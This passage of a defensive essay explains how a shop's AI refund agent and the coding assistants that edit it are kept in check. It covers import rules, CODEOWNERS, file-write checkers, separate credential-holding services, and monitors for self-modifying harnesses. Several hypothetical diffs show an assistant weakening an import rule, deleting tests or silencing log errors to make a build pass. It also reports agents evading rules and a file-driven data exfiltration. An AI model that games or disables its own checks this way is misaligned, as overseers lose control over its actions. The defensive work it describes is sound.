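General security scanners don't fill the gap. They look for known weaknesses, and even there static analysis missed 40% of the exploitable code in the study by Yu and colleagues. *Can I Check What I Designed?* (Peldszus, Reiche and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 languages for describing a system's security design with 559 checks from 36 code analysers, and found that the languages and checks had few concepts in common. An architect can use such a language to specify that some data is confidential or that a component must approve a request, but usually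 no tool will confirm that the code follows the design.

*A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the two by recovering the design from the code. Its tool, SecPatRec, starts from a *security pattern*, a standard solution described as a set of roles and the order in which they interact. In a password login, for example, one component receives the password, another fetches the stored value, and another compares the two. A language model searches the repository for the code that plays each role and marks the role as present, supplied by an outside library, or missing. A conventional program then traces the calls between those pieces of code and records their order.

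The researchers tested SecPatRec with four models on 100 examples from 93 Python and Java repositories, covering five patterns for login, access control and rate limiting. Claude Code drafted the correct answers, and two experienced engineers checked them. On average, the tool gave 84% of the roles the right status and scored 0.66 out of 1 for recovering the interactions. Most errors came from the language models, since the call tracing was perfect in 73 of the 80 cases where the model had located every role exactly. A run cost between half a cent and five cents with the two models whose prices the researchers highlight, so a team could afford to run it on every pull request.

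For security, the worst mistake is to report a safeguard that isn't there. GPT-6.1 Sol reported 18% of the missing roles as present, and the other three models reported 30% to 34%. The tracing also fails when a framework applies a check while the program runs. In Java's Spring framework, a programmer can write `@PreAuthorize` above a method, and Spring performs the permission check before calling it. No line of the source code calls the check, so SecPatRec can't find the connection. Secure-by-default frameworks often work this way, which makes them harder for a tool like SecPatRec to verify.

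SecPatRec wouldn't find the bulk refund in any case. Given a pattern for approving refunds, it would find the gate, log and payment client correctly connected in the old refund tool. It checks that a program contains the pattern, but the shop needs to know that no refund bypasses it.

The shop can get closer by testing how its registered tools behave. The test replaces the payment company with a fake one, uses each registered tool with the refund permission to request refunds of $195 and $900 on different orders, and checks that exactly $195 goes out. It would catch a tool that adds $12 for shipping after approval, or one that uses the gate's client to pay a different amount. Because the test reads its list of tools from the registry, it also covers tools added later. The nightly job isn't in the registry, so the shop has to test it separately.

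## What if the assistant edits the controls themselves?

The shop's checks are files in its repository, and a coding assistant can edit files. Suppose the assistant has written the original `bulk_refund`, the import rule has rejected it, and the engineer says only "the build is failing, please fix it". The assistant could rewrite the tool as a subclass of `Tool`. It could also do this:

```diff
# .importlinter
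 allowed_importers =
     policy.gate
+    tools.bulk_refund
```

The check now passes, and the deployed agent pays the $900 refund. Deleting the architecture test or raising the limit in `gate.py` would have had the same result. Whoever can edit a tool can also edit the base class, the tests and the import rule that are meant to restrain that tool.

Assistants do edit configuration files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that an assistant changed a YAML file in 8,031 pull requests, about 24% of the AIDev set. Many projects use YAML files to set up their automated checks, but these files also hold many other settings, and the count doesn't show how many edits weakened a check.

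### The parts that everything else depends on

James Anderson's 1972 report required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. The same requirement applies to everything the monitor relies on, which security engineers call the *trusted computing base*. NIST's glossary defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. Nibaldi's *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979) used the term for an operating system's access controls. "Trusted" means only that the system relies on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

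*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, sandbox, policy and reference monitor in an agent's trusted computing base, but excludes the model and most of the tools. The paper treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted parts, so any interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use. A coding assistant can get around even a secure interface by rewriting the source code behind it. By the same reasoning, an assistant's edits to the trusted parts should take effect only after something outside its control approves them.

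In the shop, the trusted parts include the gate, the base class, the registry, the import rule, the architecture tests and the workflow file that runs them. Others are easier to overlook. The base class stops before paying if it can't write to the log, but that depends on how `log.py` handles errors. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to "stop the crashes when the log server is down":

```diff
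# log.py
 def record(*entry):
-    server.send(entry)
+    try:
+        server.send(entry)
+    except ConnectionError:
+        pass
```

The crashes stop, but the agent now pays refunds during an outage without recording them. The gate, the base class and the tools are all unchanged, so a team that had protected only `gate.py` and `base.py` would have missed this change. That is one reason to keep the trusted computing base small enough to list.

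### Protected files and required owners

The shop can start with the assistant's own harness. Except in a few permissive modes, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to certain protected paths, and Anthropic says a deny rule blocks an action in every mode. OpenAI says Codex similarly protects a repository's `.git` folder, even when it can write to the surrounding folder. But these settings cover only one assistant, on the machines where someone has configured them. The shop also needs a control on the shared repository, where changes from every assistant arrive.

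On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns parts of a repository to people or teams:

```text
# .github/CODEOWNERS
/.github/                      @shop/payment-owners
/.importlinter                 @shop/payment-owners
/harness/                      @shop/payment-owners
/log.py                        @shop/payment-owners
/payments/                     @shop/payment-owners
/policy/                       @shop/payment-owners
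/tools/base.py                 @shop/payment-owners
/tests/test_architecture.py    @shop/payment-owners
```

Once an administrator turns on required owner review, nobody can merge a change to these files until a member of the team approves it. GitHub's *About code owners* says that GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch the pull request would merge into, so an assistant can't remove the owners in the same pull request that changes the gate. The `/.github/` line gives an owner to CODEOWNERS itself and the workflow files.

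Mistakes in a CODEOWNERS file are easy to miss. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and when several patterns match a file, only the last one applies. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* warns that CODEOWNERS is only advisory unless required review is on. Its sample file assigns `/security/` to the security team but ends with a line that assigns everything to the core team, which under GitHub's rule would override the lines above it. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes an alternative in which administrators require approval from named teams through repository or organization settings, which edits to the repository's files can't change.

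GitHub also restricts its own coding assistant. Copilot's cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either, so the engineer who wanted bulk refunds would need a colleague to approve it. Automated workflows wait until a person starts them, and GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* warns that turning off this requirement may give unreviewed code write access to the repository or its secrets. Administrators can let Copilot's code reviewer count as one of the required approvals, but the shop should not allow this for these files.

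Owners who receive too many requests may stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. Pull requests interrupt people less often than prompts do, but the shop should still keep its list of owned files short and keep code that changes every week out of those files.

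Required code-owner review wouldn't have stopped the original `bulk_refund`, which was a new file in a folder without an owner. The import rule catches that file, and code-owner review keeps the assistant from relaxing the rule.

### Checking what the assistant writes

A program can also inspect each file write before it happens. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tested how such a program should combine its warnings, using 174 constructed file writes by a coding agent, 87 with a fault and 87 harmless counterparts. Some faulty writes left the permitted folder through a disguised path or hid a password in encoded text. Others stayed inside the folder but moved or silenced tests, which the policy allowed only after human review.

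Zabolotnii compared three rules. The first allowed a write only if every mandatory check passed. The second gave each warning a weight and blocked the write if the total reached a threshold. The third checked the path the agent had declared and the format of the change.

| Rule | Let through, should have blocked (of 63) | Let through without required review (of 24) | Harmless writes refused (of 87) |
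|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 7, then 0 after a repair | 3, then 2 after a repair |
| Weighted score, with example settings from a vendor | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Declared path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The score did badly because no single warning was enough for a refusal. Its weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and its threshold was 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25 or less, any one warning is enough, and the score makes the same decisions as the first rule. For the shop, this means a passing feature test should never make up for a failed architecture test.

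The zeros in the table overstate how well the checks work, because Zabolotnii repaired the checks using the same cases that had exposed the gaps. For a fairer test, OpenAI's Codex wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The strict rule let through 35 of the 79 faulty ones. After Zabolotnii set aside cases that the checks weren't designed to catch and two errors in the test setup, the count fell to 16 of 62, or 26%. All of these cases are synthetic, so the percentage doesn't predict how often real edits would get through.

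Eight of the 16 stopped tests from running by changing what the test program collects. Some did this from outside the tests, through a `conftest.py` file or a setting. An assistant could use such a file to stop the shop's architecture test from running without changing the owned file, `test_architecture.py`. The shop should add those configuration files to CODEOWNERS and could have the merge check confirm that the architecture tests ran.

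### A refund tool with nothing to pay with

All these measures are meant to keep bad edits out of the program, but any that get in run in the same process as the payment key. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. Anthropic says of its sandboxes that credentials can't leak from them, whatever the cause, if they never enter them.

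The shop can therefore move the key and the refund rule to a separate service, with its own repository and its own machine:

```python
# refund service (the only holder of the payment key)
def refund(order_id, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        return "refuse"
    with orders.lock(order_id):
        total = ledger.total_refunded(order_id) + amount
        log.record("refund", order_id, amount, total)
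        if total > 200:
            return hold_for_human(order_id, amount)
        ledger.add(order_id, amount)
        return payment_company.refund(order_id, amount)

# payments/client.py (in the agent's repository, without the key)
def refund(order_id, amount):
    return refund_service.call("refund", order_id, amount)
```

Suppose the assistant has relaxed the import rule and merged the original `bulk_refund`. The function skips the base class and calls `client.refund` for the same three orders, but the client can now only send requests to the service. The service pays $150 and $180, holds the $900 refund for a person to review, and writes three log entries. The edit that added $12 for shipping to a $195 refund produces a request for $207, which the service also holds. If a tool splits a $900 refund into five payments, the service pays the first $200 and holds the other $700 because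 it adds up the refunds for each order.

The limit no longer depends on the base class, but the class is still worth keeping because an engineer would rather see an error before the merge than find refunds stuck in a queue.

These controls still leave gaps. A customer who talks the model into refunding a dozen $190 orders gets $2,280, because each refund is below the limit. A daily cap would reduce that loss, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends such spending limits for actions with serious consequences. The deployed agent may also be able to issue store credit or discount codes, which don't go through the refund service. An engineer could also put the payment key back into the agent's environment to get a new feature working.

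The service also must not trust the agent's program to report whether a refund was approved. If it accepted a field such as `approved_by_manager=True`, an assistant could write that line as easily as it wrote `bulk_refund`. OpenClaw's plugin code had a similar flaw because it supplied administrator rights with every call. A manager should approve a held refund in the service itself.

Such a boundary failed in another way in Anthropic's product Cowork, which limited the internet addresses Claude could reach. One permitted address was Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. Someone showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address grants access to every function available there. Similarly, if the shop's refund service had a `set_limit` function that accepted calls from the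 agent, the agent's code could raise its own limit. Anthropic adds that the failure was in the proxy it had built itself, not in the standard isolation software. The shop would also be building its refund service itself, so that code most needs careful review.

### Two published designs

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a general version of the refund service. The deployed agent proposes an action, and the system converts it to a standard form so that two descriptions of the same refund give the same result. The system then checks the action against the policy and the current state, and allows, refuses or defers it. If it allows the action, it issues a signed approval valid only for that action, and the program that carries out the action requires that approval. The approval works like the shop's `ApprovedRefund` object, except that changing the amount afterwards would invalidate the signature.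 If the policy is missing or the system times out, the action does not run.

Fatmi tested a prototype on one workstation. None of 10,000 direct calls without an approval succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 calls through a different software library. A decision took 2.24 milliseconds at the median and 9.61 at the 95th percentile. The paper also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which by its own definition means that a few attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately, but this is hard to reconcile with none of the 20,000 calls succeeding. The tests also used a program built to demand approvals, so they don't show that a company would remember to require approvals on every route to its money.

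*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) focuses more on who is making the request. Each user signs each message with a secret key, and a gateway on a separate machine verifies the signature. When the deployed agent calls a tool, the gateway checks the user's role, the call's arguments and how often the team's shared workspace has used that tool recently. The agent can't read or change the rules for these checks. A customer who writes "I am the manager" doesn't get a manager's access, because the gateway identifies users by their signatures.

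Kodathala found that in two existing agent programs, the model used the built-in tools and never went through the gateway if those tools were left on. The paper offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A script can fail the build if overlapping tools are enabled. The network can block every route out except the gateway. The gateway can hold all the passwords and keys and add them only to calls it has approved, as the shop's refund service does.

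Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted, which Kodathala acknowledges is what a rule forbidding those calls should do. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the two models tested completed all the ordinary tasks without the gateway but only 80% with it, because a list of known payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. Both models already resisted the attacks in that test, so it showed hardly any benefit from the gateway.

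The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make a decision, while a call to a model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. Neither paper's figure seems to include the time needed to reach another machine, but that is also short compared with a model's response time. Upkeep is probably the larger burden. A team using aiAuthZ has to give every user a key, keep the lists of roles and payees current, share one record of used messages among all copies of the gateway, and keep checking for tools that bypass it. The shop's much simpler service still needs someone to repair it at night, because refunds stop when it fails.

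Both authors evaluated their own designs, and neither tested edits by a coding assistant. The protection should still work against such edits where the outside service holds the credentials, because the service refuses any call that lacks approval, whatever the reason.

### When an agent writes its own harness

So far, the coding assistant and the deployed agent have been separate systems. Some agents now change their own tools, instructions and settings, so they write some of their own controls.

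Gertler and colleagues describe how an agent could lose its restrictions gradually, which they call "progressive envelope degradation". It edits a test so that incomplete output passes, then gives a new tool permission to write, and later turns off the approval that governed that tool. A reviewer might accept each change, but together they leave a tool that can write without approval and a test that no longer catches bad results.

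*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a related effect, in which updates that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In its illustration, one update adds Bob to the group that may use the bank account, and another adds the account details to the agent's memory. Together they give Bob access to the account. The researchers automatically generated updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. They kept only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone was both safe and useful.

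| Benchmark | Pairs that were safe separately | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that caused a violation only when all three were present. The study used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, and the rates depend heavily on the benchmark. Still, it shows that approving each change separately doesn't guarantee a safe result. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so they built a monitor that tracks which updates might interact and checks any action that brings them together. The monitor examined only 20% to 34% of actions, and at most 1.27% of the eligible combinations still failed.

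Designers of self-editing agents largely agree on what the agent should not control. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, says that a harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs, and that an edited version must not have broader access than its parent. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) follows similar advice in its experiments and recommends that people review the evolved code before using it. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent can rewrite its instructions but not the gate that decides which revisions to keep. That design assumes the agent isn't trying to get around the gate. Zabolotnii cites a reported incident in which a self-modifying agent found a way around its rules and kept it for later use.

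To make gradual loss visible, Gertler and colleagues propose that every harness declare which of its parts may change, and record its settings at the start of a run, every important change, and its settings at the end. The agent should only be able to add to this record. An agent that can disable an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the record, so something independent has to compare the record with the settings actually in force. In the shop, a nightly program could compare the live refund limit and the list of owned files with the versions the owners last approved. The proposal hasn't been tested, and Gertler and colleagues note in their example based on Claude Code that the product doesn't produce these run records by itself.

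### What an outside check can't see

The refund service receives an order number and an amount. It doesn't receive the customer's complaint, which was about a different order, or any record that the deployed agent has already sent a replacement lamp. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary authorization systems can't govern agents because they check each request separately, without considering the overall plan, so a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorized. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a "semantic gap" between the level at which people express a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. For example, an operating system can stop a browser from writing to a folder, but only the browser has the information needed to decide which website should receive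 a cookie.

Part of the answer is for the outside check to take the agent's earlier actions into account. Tallam proposes a system that tracks the whole session, so that an agent that has read confidential files can't then send messages outside the company. Its core makes decisions in microseconds, but nobody has yet tested the full system with live agents. The shop's service tracks a little history when it adds up the refunds for each order.

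However much the service remembers, though, it can't determine whether a refund is deserved, and Fatmi deliberately excludes that question from Faramesh. The shop's program is a better place for it. A refund tool can look up the delivery record and check whether a replacement has gone out, and the base class can require every refund tool to do so. If an assistant broke that check in a later edit, some customers would get refunds they shouldn't, but any refund above $200 would still need a person's approval.

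A related worry is that capable models will find ways through any outer boundary, and agents have already got past such boundaries in reported incidents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that those boundaries were incomplete, but acknowledges that complete ones are difficult to build. It also notes that explicit rules have a practical advantage, because narrowing what a rule permits can't allow anything it previously blocked, as long as the enforcement works and stays the same. The shop can lower its limit from $200 to $100 and know, without rereading the agent's code, that the service will still hold every refund it would have held before.
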